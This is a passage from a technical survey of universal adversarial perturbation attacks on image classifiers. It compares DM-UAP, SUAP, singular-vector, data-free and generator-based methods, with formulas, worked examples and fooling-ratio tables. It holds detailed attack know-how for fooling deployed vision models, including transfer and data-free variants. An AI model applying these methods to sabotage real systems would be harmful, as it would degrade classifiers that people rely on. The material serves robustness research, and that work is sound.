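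The image term also connects this method with SGA. The network receives only the sum x + v, so a small change to an image affects that image's loss in the same way as an equal change to v. A pattern that stays effective under every small shift to the images therefore also stays effective under equally small shifts to itself, as expected at a broad optimum. The image condition is stricter because each image can shift differently.

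The order of the two minimizations can affect the result only because the algorithm solves them approximately. Exact solutions would give the same minimum in either order. The image shift uses gradients from weights that have already changed, so reversing the stages gives a different pair of weight and image shifts. This difference almost disappears when both radii are small enough for a linear approximation.

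The radii determine how difficult the training is. If ρ is zero, only the images change, much as in AT-UAP. If r is zero, only the weights change. If both are zero, the method reduces to ordinary mini-batch training with Adam. If the radii are too large, the shifted network may no longer resemble the one the attacker wants to fool.

DM-UAP therefore increases the radii during training, a strategy known as curriculum learning. At first, v is weak and the network labels most images correctly. Large shifts at this stage could make the network so confident that cross-entropy would provide almost no gradient for improving v. Starting with small radii lets v become effective before it is trained against more resistant pairs.

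Adam's rescaled running average of gradients also reduces the cancellation that sign steps cause. With Adam's usual settings, the two gradients in the four-pixel example would change the pattern by about α(−0.26, 1.80, 1.84, 1.66), compared with α(0, 2, 2, 0) for sign steps. Adam therefore preserves most of the change to the last pixel, although it still loses the change to the first. A comparison between DM-UAP and plain SPGD thus measures the effects of both the optimiser and the shifts.

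The shifts add computation and memory use. If the algorithm makes a steps on the weights and b steps on the images, each update of v requires a + b + 1 gradients per image. A graphics card also has to hold the shifted weights and their gradient alongside the original weights. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so each additional copy takes roughly 550 megabytes at the usual precision. AT-UAP avoids this because it never changes the weights.

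With only 500 training images, DM-UAP reportedly raised the average fooling ratio by 12.1% over the previous best method, a large gain for so few images. The gain reflects the combined effect of the weight shifts, the image shifts and the curriculum, so it does not isolate the effect of the weight shifts.

### Nearby weights and different networks

Varying the weights has the most obvious value when the target is a slightly different version of the surrogate, perhaps after fine-tuning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, give a formal version of this point. They define the "transferability gap" as the difference between a pattern's average loss on the images used to compute it and its average loss on new images. In the white-box case, surrogate and target have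 the same weights. In the black-box case, the weights differ, and the gap can grow by at most

C·W₁(w_s, w_t),

where w_s and w_t are the weights of the surrogate and the target, C limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights, and W₁ measures the distance between the two distributions of weights. If the distance is small, the pattern should work almost as well on the target. Lowering the sensitivity to the weights, as DM-UAP tries to do, should help in the same way.

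However, Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture. Their bound doesn't cover transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, because the weights of the two networks have no common coordinates. Even two networks with the same architecture can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units and all their connections rearranges the weights without changing any output. The radius around a surrogate's weights is therefore a poor measure of how different another network is.

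Weight shifts could still improve transfer to other architectures indirectly. A pattern that still works when the surrogate's weights change may rely less on quirks of that network and more on features that many networks recognise. A direct test would set DM-UAP's weight radius to zero, keep the image shifts, curriculum and number of gradients the same, and compare the results with those of full DM-UAP on different architectures. An overall improvement for DM-UAP wouldn't show that weight shifts help, because image shifts alone might improve transfer.

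An attacker can also vary the network directly by training v on several networks at once. Liu and colleagues did this with AlexNet and VGG-16, averaging the two networks' losses. The table compares the resulting SGA pattern with patterns computed on only one of them.

| Surrogate | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.0% | 60.6% | 35.3% |
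| VGG-16 | 53.7% | 93.1% | 48.8% |
| Both | 66.2% | 88.5% | 51.0% |

The combined pattern's fooling ratio on GoogLeNet was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the better single-surrogate pattern. On ResNet-152 the gain was only 2.3 points, and on VGG-19 the combined pattern did worse than the pattern computed on VGG-16, a closely related network. On each surrogate, the combined pattern also had a lower white-box fooling ratio than the pattern computed for that surrogate alone. Using varied surrogates can therefore help a great deal, but the benefit depends on the target.

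Each additional surrogate normally adds another gradient computation to every step. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) avoids much of this computation in attacks on CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. It draws on a large collection of N image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) but selects only k of them for each update. With N = 64 and k = 4, one update would need four encoder gradients per image instead of 64.

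The algorithm selects encoders based on their accumulated reward and how often it has already used them. An encoder's reward is higher when the current pattern fails to fool it, so training concentrates on the more resistant encoders, though the algorithm can also return to those it has used less. Like DM-UAP, the method trains against difficult models, but it chooses among existing networks instead of creating variants of one. That seems a more direct approach to transfer between architectures. The results can't be used to determine how much weight shifts help against ImageNet classifiers, because success against CLIP encoders is a different measure from the fooling ratio on those classifiers.

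### A fixed constraint and random noise

Jin and colleagues also change the update itself. Their algorithm, SUAP, adds random noise to each gradient step:

v_next = Π(v + η∇L + √(2η/β)·z).

Here η is the step size, z is Gaussian noise, Π moves the result back into the permitted range, and β controls the amount of noise. Quadrupling β halves the noise. Unlike SPGD, this formula keeps the sizes of the gradient entries, so it does not cause the cancellation in the four-pixel example. The noise resembles the variation from SGA's small inner batches, except that its strength does not depend on the images.

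SUAP's second change concerns the permitted range. An attacker has to keep v within its l-infinity budget and the perturbed image's pixel values between 0 and 255. If the budget is 10, a black pixel allows changes from 0 to 10 and a white pixel in the same position in another image allows changes from −10 to 0, so only a change of 0 satisfies both.

Jin and colleagues prove that if an algorithm clips v separately for each training image, and v converges, the final pattern must satisfy the limits of every image. In a large collection, this could force many entries of v to zero. SUAP instead averages the lower and upper limits for each pixel across the images and uses the resulting range throughout. If 5% of images are black at a certain pixel, 5% are white and the rest allow the full budget of 10 in either direction, the range is −9.5 to 9.5. The final pattern may need slight clipping on some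 images, but it retains most of its strength.

Their proof applies to fewer existing algorithms than they suggest. They include the methods of Moosavi-Dezfooli and of Shafahi among those that clip v for each image. But both methods, as usually described, restrict v only to the budget, and SGA's pseudocode does the same. An implementation can clip each perturbed image to 0–255 without changing the stored v, so that a black pixel in one image doesn't prevent v from changing the same pixel in others.

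Jin and colleagues also analyze how much v depends on individual training images by comparing the patterns from two training sets that differ in a single image. If the patterns are close, one image has little influence, and the white-box transferability gap is small. For SUAP, their upper bound on this gap first falls exponentially with the number of updates, then rises roughly with the square root of that number until it reaches a fixed limit. They report that their experiments agree with the bound.

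A small gap between performance on training images and new ones does not necessarily mean a strong attack, since random noise does almost equally badly on both. With 10,000 training images, even the original algorithm's patterns worked almost as well on new images, so better generalisation could add little. SUAP's added stability is likely to matter more with small training sets.

### More than one pattern

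All these changes leave a single pattern that has to work on very different images. Li, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, relax this requirement. They train K patterns, each within the same l-infinity budget, together with a second network that selects one of them for each new image. If pⱼ(x) is the probability that this network assigns to pattern vⱼ, the method minimises the sum over all training images of

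p₁(x)·ℓ(x, v₁) + … + p_K(x)·ℓ(x, v_K),

where a lower ℓ means a more successful attack.

Training alternates between the patterns and the selector. Each pattern improves on the images the selector assigns to it, so the patterns can specialise. If two patterns each fool the model on 80% of images, perfect selection could fool it on 80% to 100%, depending on how much their failures overlap. The overlap can be large for ordinary patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that five patterns for VGG-16 failed on mostly the same images. Training the patterns together is meant to reduce this overlap, and an extended version gives them different loss functions to make them more diverse.

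Selecting a pattern takes about 2.4 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3060 graphics card, so the attack remains fast. However, the complete attack is no longer a universal perturbation in the strict sense, because the change now depends on the image. Its fooling ratio measures K patterns and a selector together, so a fair comparison with SGA or DM-UAP would have to use K = 1.

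## Perturbations computed from few images or none

The gradient methods work best with thousands of training images, but an attacker may have few or none. Several methods therefore ignore the predicted labels and look for a pattern that strongly disturbs the network's hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between the pixels and the final scores.

### The vector that a layer stretches most

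Let f(x) be the list of values that one hidden layer produces for image x. The Jacobian matrix J(x) contains the derivative of each of these values with respect to each pixel value. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the v that makes J(x)v as large as possible. They expect a large disturbance in one layer to spread through the later layers and change the label. The vector they want is the (p,q)-singular vector of a matrix A, which

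maximises ‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

The maximum is the (p,q)-singular value. When p = q = 2, the maximizing vector and the maximum are the ordinary leading singular vector and singular value. For an l-infinity limit on the perturbation, p = ∞. Since Av grows in proportion to v, the attacker can solve the problem for a limit of 1 and multiply the resulting v by 10 for a limit of 10.

To get a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians for a small batch of images vertically and use the resulting matrix as A. This is the same as maximising the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q over the images. The calculation needs no labels.

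### The generalised power method

The power method starts from a random vector and repeats the update

v ← ψ_p′(Aᵀψ_q(Av)),

dividing v by its p-norm after each update. Here ψᵣ replaces every entry t with sign(t)·|t|^(r−1), and p′ is the number for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. If p is infinite, then p′ = 1, and ψ₁ keeps only the sign of each entry. If q = 2, ψ₂ leaves its input as it is. The update is then simply

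v ← sign(AᵀAv).

Suppose A has the rows (3, −1) and (1, −1), and v starts at (1, 1).

1. Multiply by A: Av = (3 − 1, 1 − 1) = (2, 0).
2. Multiply by Aᵀ: Aᵀ(2, 0) = (6, −2).
3. Keep the signs: v = (1, −1).

The new vector gives Av = (4, 2), which has length 4.47, compared with 2 for the old vector. A second iteration produces (14, −6), which has the same signs as the new vector, so the method has converged. With a budget of 10, the perturbation is (10, −10). Because the update keeps only signs, every pixel value normally changes by the full budget.

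The method can also stop at a poor answer. If the rows of A are (3, −1) and (1, −3) and v starts at (1, 1), then AᵀAv = (4, 4), so v never changes. Av then has length 2.83, while v = (1, −1) would give 5.66. Trying several random starting vectors reduces this risk.

The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a special case. It uses one image and the loss in place of the hidden layer, so A has a single row, the gradient g. One update then gives sign(g) or its negative.

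### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

For one image, the Jacobian of VGG-19's first pooling layer has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that a matrix stacking the Jacobians for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes of memory. The power method uses only products of this matrix and its transpose with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without constructing the matrix.

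To compute Aᵀu, the program forms the number u·f(x) and takes its gradient with respect to the pixels. In the two-by-two example, u = (2, 0) gives u·f(x) = 6x₁ − 2x₂, whose gradient is (6, −2), matching step 2.

To compute Av, the program differentiates v·(Aᵀu) with respect to u. This expression equals u·(Av), so its gradient is Av. Neither calculation goes deeper into the network than the chosen layer, so each iteration takes little computation when that layer is early.

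### Results with 64 images and fewer

Khrulkov and Oseledets used p = ∞, q = 10 and the same 64 images for every pattern. They scaled the patterns to a budget of 10 and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Hidden layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling ratio | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
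| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

On ResNet-50, the first convolutional layer gave the best pattern, with 44%, and three later layers gave 34% or 35%.

A larger singular value does not mean a higher fooling ratio. On both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest value in the table produced the best pattern, so an attacker has to test patterns from several layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values still roughly predict which network is easier to fool, with VGG-19 easier than VGG-16. But VGG-16 has the larger value for every layer in the table.

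A pattern computed from 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the validation images. Adding images hardly helped, and with q = 5 the fooling ratio levelled off at about 63%. Sixteen images may be nearly enough because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so each image supplies thousands of local examples. The plateau suggests that the objective limits how well the pattern works, since it measures the disturbance in a single layer and more images cannot correct for that.

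The patterns transferred well between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the patterns computed on those two networks did (52% and 44%).

Khrulkov and Oseledets say that the iterative DeepFool method needs roughly 3,000 images for similar ratios. They took this number from the 2017 paper's graph for GoogLeNet, so it is only a rough guide to VGG-19. In their own tests on a Tesla K80 graphics card, the older method took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached a ratio of roughly 20%. Their method reached about 60% with 32 images and 30 iterations, which they estimate took about one minute. Their method therefore has a large advantage when few images are available, even if the figure of 3,000 is imprecise.

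Later tests on other networks were less favourable. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) computed singular-vector patterns from 256 images, again with a budget of 10, and chose the best layer and q for each network. The fooling ratio was 50.1% on ResNet-101, 35.9% on ResNet-152 and 13.5% on EfficientNet-B3, the last barely more than random noise achieves. It was 26.0% on ViT, a transformer that processes an image as square patches. SPGD did worse with the same number of images, reaching 15.1% on ResNet-152.

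### A sparse version

Kuvshinova and colleagues mainly propose a perturbation that changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. They add a step to the power method that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero before taking signs. With k = 2, for example, (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.7) becomes (1, 0, 0, −1). The algorithm starts with a large k and lowers it gradually, because cutting most entries at once could trap it in a poor solution.

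With 5% of pixels changed, the sparse patterns fooled ResNet-152 on 94.8% of test images, DenseNet-161 on 89.1% and ViT on 52.5%. These ratios are not comparable with those at a budget of 10, because each selected pixel value could change by as much as 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is enough to turn black into white, so the pattern is plainly visible.

### Over-activating the hidden layers

Without any images, there is no x at which to compute a Jacobian. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, instead feed the perturbation to the network by itself. They start from random values and minimise

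−log(a₁(v)·a₂(v)·…·a_K(v)),

where aᵢ(v) is the mean activation of convolutional layer i when v is the input. Mopuri and Garg measure activations after the ReLU operation, which sets negative values to zero. The idea is that a pattern which strongly activates every layer will drown out the features of whatever photograph the attacker later adds it to.

The product favours patterns that affect all layers. Mean activations of 1 and 9 in two layers have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their product is 9 instead of 25. Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger patterns than the sum.

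Fast Feature Fool shrinks the pattern to the range from −5 to 5 every 300 updates to keep pixel values from getting stuck at the limit of 10. This rescaling preserves the pattern's structure.

GD-UAP, the later method of Mopuri and colleagues, shrinks the pattern only when the share of pixels at the limit has almost stopped rising. It also replaces the mean activation with the Euclidean length of the layer's output:

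−log(‖l₁(v)‖₂·‖l₂(v)‖₂·…·‖l_K(v)‖₂).

The attacker can also add random noise d to the perturbation v as a substitute for a photograph, so that the layers receive d + v instead of v. Mopuri and colleagues draw d from a normal distribution with the same mean as the training images and a spread that keeps 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. The noise matters because v only ranges from −10 to 10, while the photographs in a real attack have a far wider range. Real images can replace the noise if they are available.

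The table gives white-box fooling ratios on ImageNet in percent, with a budget of 10.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, pattern alone | GD-UAP, with noise | GD-UAP, with real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| VGG-F | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| VGG-16 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 |
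| ResNet-152 | – | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 |

Without noise, GD-UAP is not clearly better than Fast Feature Fool, and it does worse on both VGG networks. Noise adds 11.7 points on average, and real images add another 12.1. Much of the benefit of real images for this objective therefore comes from their realistic range of pixel values. ResNet-152 is an exception, since noise closes only a fifth of the gap between using the pattern alone and using real images.

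Mopuri and colleagues compared the outputs of VGG-16's layers with and without the perturbation and found that the relative change grew with depth, which supports the idea that disturbances accumulate.

The iterative DeepFool method cannot use noise in this way. On GoogLeNet, the same kind of noise gave it a fooling ratio of 10.6%, about the same as a random pattern. This is likely because the steps that change a noise image's label are a poor guide to where the boundary lies near photographs.

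The method also did worse with images unlike the target network's training data. When computed from Places-205, a collection of scenes, its perturbation fooled an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet on only 28.2% of images. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that methods based on changing labels need images from the target network's training distribution. That seems too general, because DF-UAP's fooling rate on VGG-16 fell by less than half a percentage point when Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet photographs with scenes.

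### Artificial images with the cosine loss

Gaussian noise has the right range of values, but its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, unlike those of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Cos-UAP on artificial "jigsaw" images made up of separate regions. Weng and colleagues explain that these images are smooth within small areas and mix coarse and fine patterns.

The cosine loss suits these images because it needs no true labels, which jigsaw images do not have.

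The patterns computed from artificial images fooled the five usual networks on 84.1% of images on average, compared with 94.2% for the same loss function with real photographs. The fooling rate was only 2.9 points lower on GoogLeNet but nearly 25 points lower on ResNet-152 (65.4% instead of 90.2%).

### TRM-UAP: positive and negative activations

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind SGA, return to the hidden layers in *TRM-UAP*. They criticize GD-UAP for strengthening only activations that are already positive and for treating all layers alike.

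Let Cᵢ⁺ contain the positive outputs of convolutional layer i before ReLU, and Cᵢ⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. TRM-UAP maximises

[log‖C₁⁺‖₂ + … + log‖C_m⁺‖₂] − α·[log‖C₁⁻‖₂ + … + log‖C_n⁻‖₂].

With α = 1 and m = n, this is the logarithm of the product of the ratios of positive to negative activation in the first m layers. Setting α to zero and including all layers gives GD-UAP's objective.

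The negative term matters because ReLU blocks gradients from units with negative values. Suppose two units in a layer have values of −0.2 and −3 before ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for both, so GD-UAP gets no gradient from either in that layer. If these are the layer's only negative values, the derivatives of −log‖C⁻‖₂ are about 0.02 and 0.33, and both push the values up. The unit at −0.2 gets the smaller push but is much closer to zero. Once it becomes positive, the other term can raise it further. In tests with ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, adding the negative term raised fooling ratios by about 8 to 18 points.

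TRM-UAP leaves out later layers because early ones tend to detect general features that many networks share. The cut-off differs between networks. On ResNet-152, the method keeps positive activations from the first 30% of convolutional layers and negative activations from the first 20%, while on AlexNet it keeps all positive activations. It trains on Gaussian noise and jigsaw images, which become more complex as training goes on.

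The method reached an average fooling ratio of 86.4%, 2.3 points above the cosine loss with jigsaw images. ResNet-152 remained difficult, at 67.5%.

### PSP-UAP: the pattern as its own training image

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use the unfinished perturbation as a source of training images. They noticed that the network classifies different parts of a perturbation differently. For example, DenseNet-121 labelled one whole perturbation "safe", but crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

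Each update of their method, PSP-UAP, works as follows.

1. Add random noise to the current pattern v.
2. Cut ten random regions from the sum and enlarge each to full size. These are the training images x₁ to x₁₀.
3. Add v to each one, then apply a randomly chosen rotation, change of scale or shuffling of blocks.
4. Update v to increase the activations in the network's convolutional layers, giving more weight to images whose predictions v has hardly changed.
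5. Clip v to the budget.

The transformations discourage a pattern from depending on exact pixel positions. They made results worse when Lee and colleagues applied them to plain noise, but helped with the cropped images, which already contain recognisable features.

The published loss does not weight the images as described. It is the negative sum of log(wₙ·‖Aᵢ‖₂) over images and layers, where wₙ is the weight of image n and Aᵢ is the activation of layer i. This logarithm equals log wₙ + log ‖Aᵢ‖₂, so a fixed weight only adds a constant to the loss and does not change the gradient. Weighting improved the results in the experiments, so the code may multiply the logarithm by wₙ instead.

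### The remaining gap

The table lists white-box fooling ratios in percent at a budget of 10. Only SGA computes its patterns from photographs, using 10,000 of them.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, rerun for the TRM-UAP paper | 85.2 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 70.9 |
| Cosine loss with jigsaw images | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 84.1 |
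| TRM-UAP | 93.5 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| AT-UAP, trained on noise | 96.7 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 73.2 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| PSP-UAP | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| SGA with momentum | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 95.9 |

PSP-UAP has the highest average fooling rate among the data-free methods that Lee and colleagues compared, mainly because of its result on ResNet-152. It still trails SGA by 6.0 points: 10.0% of images keep their label under PSP-UAP, about two and a half times the 4.1% under SGA. The gap ranges from 2.1 points on VGG-16 to 10.7 on GoogLeNet. Lee and colleagues did not test DM-UAP, the image-based method from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, so the gap to the strongest current methods may be larger.

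Small differences between the data-free methods are weak evidence that one is better, because results depend heavily on the set-up. GD-UAP scored higher in the rerun than in the original paper on VGG-16 (90.0% against 63.1%), but lower on GoogLeNet (45.9% against 71.4%).

In transfer tests, the order is reversed. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, PSP-UAP fooled the target on 70.4% of images and SGA on 63.9%. PSP-UAP did better in 14 of the pairs. This does not show that training without photographs improves transfer, because TRM-UAP, which also trains without photographs, averaged only 60.0%, and PSP-UAP transforms its training images while SGA does not. Adding the same transformations to SGA would make the comparison fairer.

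### Saving images and saving computation

"Data-free" usually means no photograph contributes to the gradient. Most of these methods still use photographs to decide when to stop or which pattern to keep. Mopuri and Garg test their method on 1,000 held-out images. GD-UAP uses 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC rather than ImageNet, which makes the requirement easier to meet. TRM-UAP also checks its progress on a substitute dataset. Lee and colleagues chose PSP-UAP's settings using ImageNet training images, so their result depends indirectly on data the attacker supposedly lacks.

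Fast Feature Fool saves computation. Mopuri and Garg timed it on a Titan X graphics card against the iterative DeepFool method with 10,000 images.

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | Iterative DeepFool method | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 69 s | 3,507 s | 50 |
| CaffeNet | 54 s | 3,947 s | 73 |
| GoogLeNet | 128 s | 13,781 s | 108 |

The faster patterns are also weaker, most clearly on GoogLeNet (56.4% against 78.9%), so these are not speed-ups at equal success.

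Later data-free methods lose much of this saving. PSP-UAP makes up to 10,000 updates with ten artificial images each, which requires up to 100,000 image gradients, plus further forward passes to calculate the weights. DF-UAP's targeted runs used 32,000 gradients on real photographs. An attacker who has photographs can probably get a stronger pattern with less computation by using them in a white-box attack.

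The singular-vector method can reduce both the number of images and the amount of computation needed. Its one-minute run processed 32 images 30 times each, using only the early layers of VGG-19. But finding the best settings can take far more computation than the final run. For the sparse version, Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each pattern from 256 images but used 5,000 others to choose the settings, and the search over nine networks took 765 GPU hours.

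## Generator networks and evolutionary search

The methods described so far adjust the pattern's values directly and produce one pattern per run. A generator network instead turns random numbers into patterns, so once it is trained, new random numbers can give a new universal perturbation almost at once. Three groups published this idea within four days of one another in December 2017. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, call their generator a universal adversarial network (UAN). Poursaeed and colleagues introduced GAP in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, and Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, added a reward for producing varied patterns.

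### How a generator learns

The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In the attack, the target classifier replaces the discriminator, and its weights stay fixed. Training needs no example patterns because the classifier's output shows whether a pattern works.

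1. Draw a random input s.
2. Run the generator to get a raw pattern G(s).
3. Scale this pattern to the budget to get v.
4. Add v to a batch of images and clip each sum to the valid pixel range.
5. Run the classifier on the perturbed images and compute the loss.
6. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and update the generator's weights.

If θ stands for the generator's weights, step 6 computes

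∇_θ L = Jᵀ∇ᵥL,

where J contains the derivative of every pattern value with respect to every weight. SPGD would use ∇ᵥL to change the pattern itself. Generator training therefore needs the same gradient from the classifier, plus the work of passing it through a second network. Each weight affects many pixels, and it also affects the patterns for other random inputs.

The three methods keep the pattern within its size limit in different ways. GAP scales down the whole pattern by one factor if it is too large. With a limit of 10, raw values of (5, −10, 30) become (1.7, −3.3, 10). The UAN starts at, for example, a tenth of the permitted size and grows the pattern whenever the training loss stops falling. NAG's last layer applies the tanh function to each value separately, which maps it to between −1 and 1, and then multiplies the result by the limit of 10. Raw values of (0.5, −1, 3) become (4.6,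 −7.6, 9.95), so any number of pixels can approach the limit.

### Three loss functions

Let p_c be the probability that the classifier gives to the original label c after the perturbation. The untargeted losses, which the generators minimise, are:

- UAN: max(log p_c − max log pᵢ, 0) + α‖v‖ₚ, with the inner maximum over all i ≠ c
- GAP: −log(−log p_c)
- NAG: −log(1 − p_c), plus the diversity term.

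For the UAN and NAG, c is the network's prediction on the clean image, while GAP uses the true label. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the UAN's first term is the bounded logit loss that Zhang and colleagues later used in CD-UAP. Its second term, with α = 4, favours smaller patterns even within the budget. GAP also has a version that raises the probability of the label to which the network gave the lowest probability on the clean image. Poursaeed and colleagues found the two versions competitive, but a logit-based loss worked best on Inception-v3.

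All three losses correct a weakness of plain cross-entropy, whose gradient is largest on images that the pattern already fools. The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to the original label's logit, calculated from the formulas for one image that still gets its original label and one that no longer does.

| Loss | p_c = 90% | p_c = 1%, another label leads |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 |
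| UAN, first term | 1 | 0 |
| GAP | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| NAG, without the diversity term | 0.90 | 0.01 |

For NAG, the derivative is p_c, so an image's influence falls smoothly with the network's confidence in the old label. The GAP figures apply if the program takes the outer logarithm for each image separately. Taking it after averaging over a batch would rescale the whole gradient without changing the imbalance between images.

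### Rewarding different patterns

A generator can minimise a fooling loss by ignoring its random input and always producing the same strong pattern. NAG discourages this. For each batch of images x₁ to x_B, it generates as many patterns and adds one to each image. It then shuffles the patterns, so that every image gets a different one, and runs the classifier again. The diversity term is

L_d = −Σ d(f(xₙ + vₙ), f(xₙ + vₙ′)),

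where f gives the classifier's output probabilities, vₙ and vₙ′ are the two patterns added to image xₙ, and d is the cosine distance. Since the photograph is the same both times, only the change of pattern can cause a difference. The term rewards patterns that lead to different answers. Two patterns that look different but turn every image into "brain coral" would earn almost nothing.

Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many labels account for 95% of the predictions on perturbed images. On ResNet-50, they varied λ, the weight of the diversity term.

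| λ | Fooling ratio | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 62 labels and lowers the fooling ratio by 2.4 percentage points, while the next increase adds only 33 labels and lowers the ratio by 10.4 points. The default of 1 is therefore a sensible compromise, but measuring how much variety the λ term creates would require a run with λ = 0.

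On VGG-F, 95% of predictions under NAG's patterns fall across 257 labels, compared with 173 for the iterative DeepFool method. The NAG figure comes from a histogram averaged over ten patterns. Averaging alone can raise the count, because each pattern may favour different labels, so the comparison is fair only if the DeepFool count also covers ten patterns.

Mopuri and colleagues also say that repeated runs of the older algorithm produce very similar patterns, whereas the five patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular. Both can be right, since two fine textures can look alike to a person while their pixel values are uncorrelated. For example, shifting a regular wave pattern sideways by a quarter of a wavelength makes it perpendicular to the original.

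NAG's patterns also change gradually with the random input. For ResNet-152, ten patterns generated along a line between two inputs changed smoothly from one to the next, and all kept a high fooling ratio. This is good evidence that the generator has learned a continuous family of patterns instead of memorising a few.

The UAN has no diversity term, but its outputs still differ. During training on VGG-19, Hayes and Danezis compared patterns from two random inputs using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity never rose above 0.8, while the mean squared difference kept growing. Varying the inputs reduced the attack's success little or not at all. On three CIFAR-10 networks, training with a single fixed input gave error rates of 66.1%, 85.9% and 76.0%, compared with 66.6%, 85.1% and 75.0% for varying inputs.

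For universal attacks, GAP trains its generator on one fixed noise image. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that changing this image yields diverse perturbations, but report no test of this. There is no obvious reason for a generator trained on only one input to work well on another, so GAP is better understood as a way to compute a single perturbation.

### Success against the 2017 method

With an l-infinity budget of 10 and 10,000 training images, NAG did better than the published results of the iterative DeepFool method on five of six networks. Its white-box figures are averages over 100 generated patterns per network, and its transfer figures are averages over ten.

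| Network | NAG | Iterative DeepFool method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| **White-box average** | 88.3% | 84.3% |
| **Average transfer among the six** | 62.6% | 52.3% |

The gain in transfer is more than twice the white-box gain. NAG's patterns for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 80.6% of images, more than the patterns another generator had learned for VGG-16 itself. That generator's patterns were evidently far from the best possible.

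NAG can also train one generator on several classifiers by adding their losses. A generator trained on all seven networks in the study (these six and ResNet-50) fooled them on 80.1% of images on average, about eight points less than separate generators did. Training on several networks helped against networks not used in training. A generator trained on four networks fooled the other three on 76.4% of images, while the best generator trained on one of the four reached 71.3%.

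GAP improved on the original l-infinity results for VGG-16 (83.7% against 78.3%) and VGG-19 (80.1% against 77.8%). Poursaeed and colleagues also list a gain on Inception, but they compare GAP on Inception-v3 with the older method on GoogLeNet, a different network. With an l2 budget of 2,000, GAP did better than the older method on VGG-16 and VGG-19 but much worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%). GAP also contributed targeted attacks, which made Inception-v3 give the chosen label on 52.0% of images on average over ten randomly chosen labels.

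Hayes and Danezis reran the older algorithm and report error rates, which also count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Under the l-infinity budget, the UAN raised the error rate to 84.6% on VGG-19, 88.1% on ResNet-152 and 77.1% on Inception-V3, compared with 82.3%, 87.9% and 73.8% for the older algorithm. Under the l2 budget, the UAN was ahead in only two of six validation comparisons, although Hayes and Danezis say that it consistently outperforms the older algorithm.

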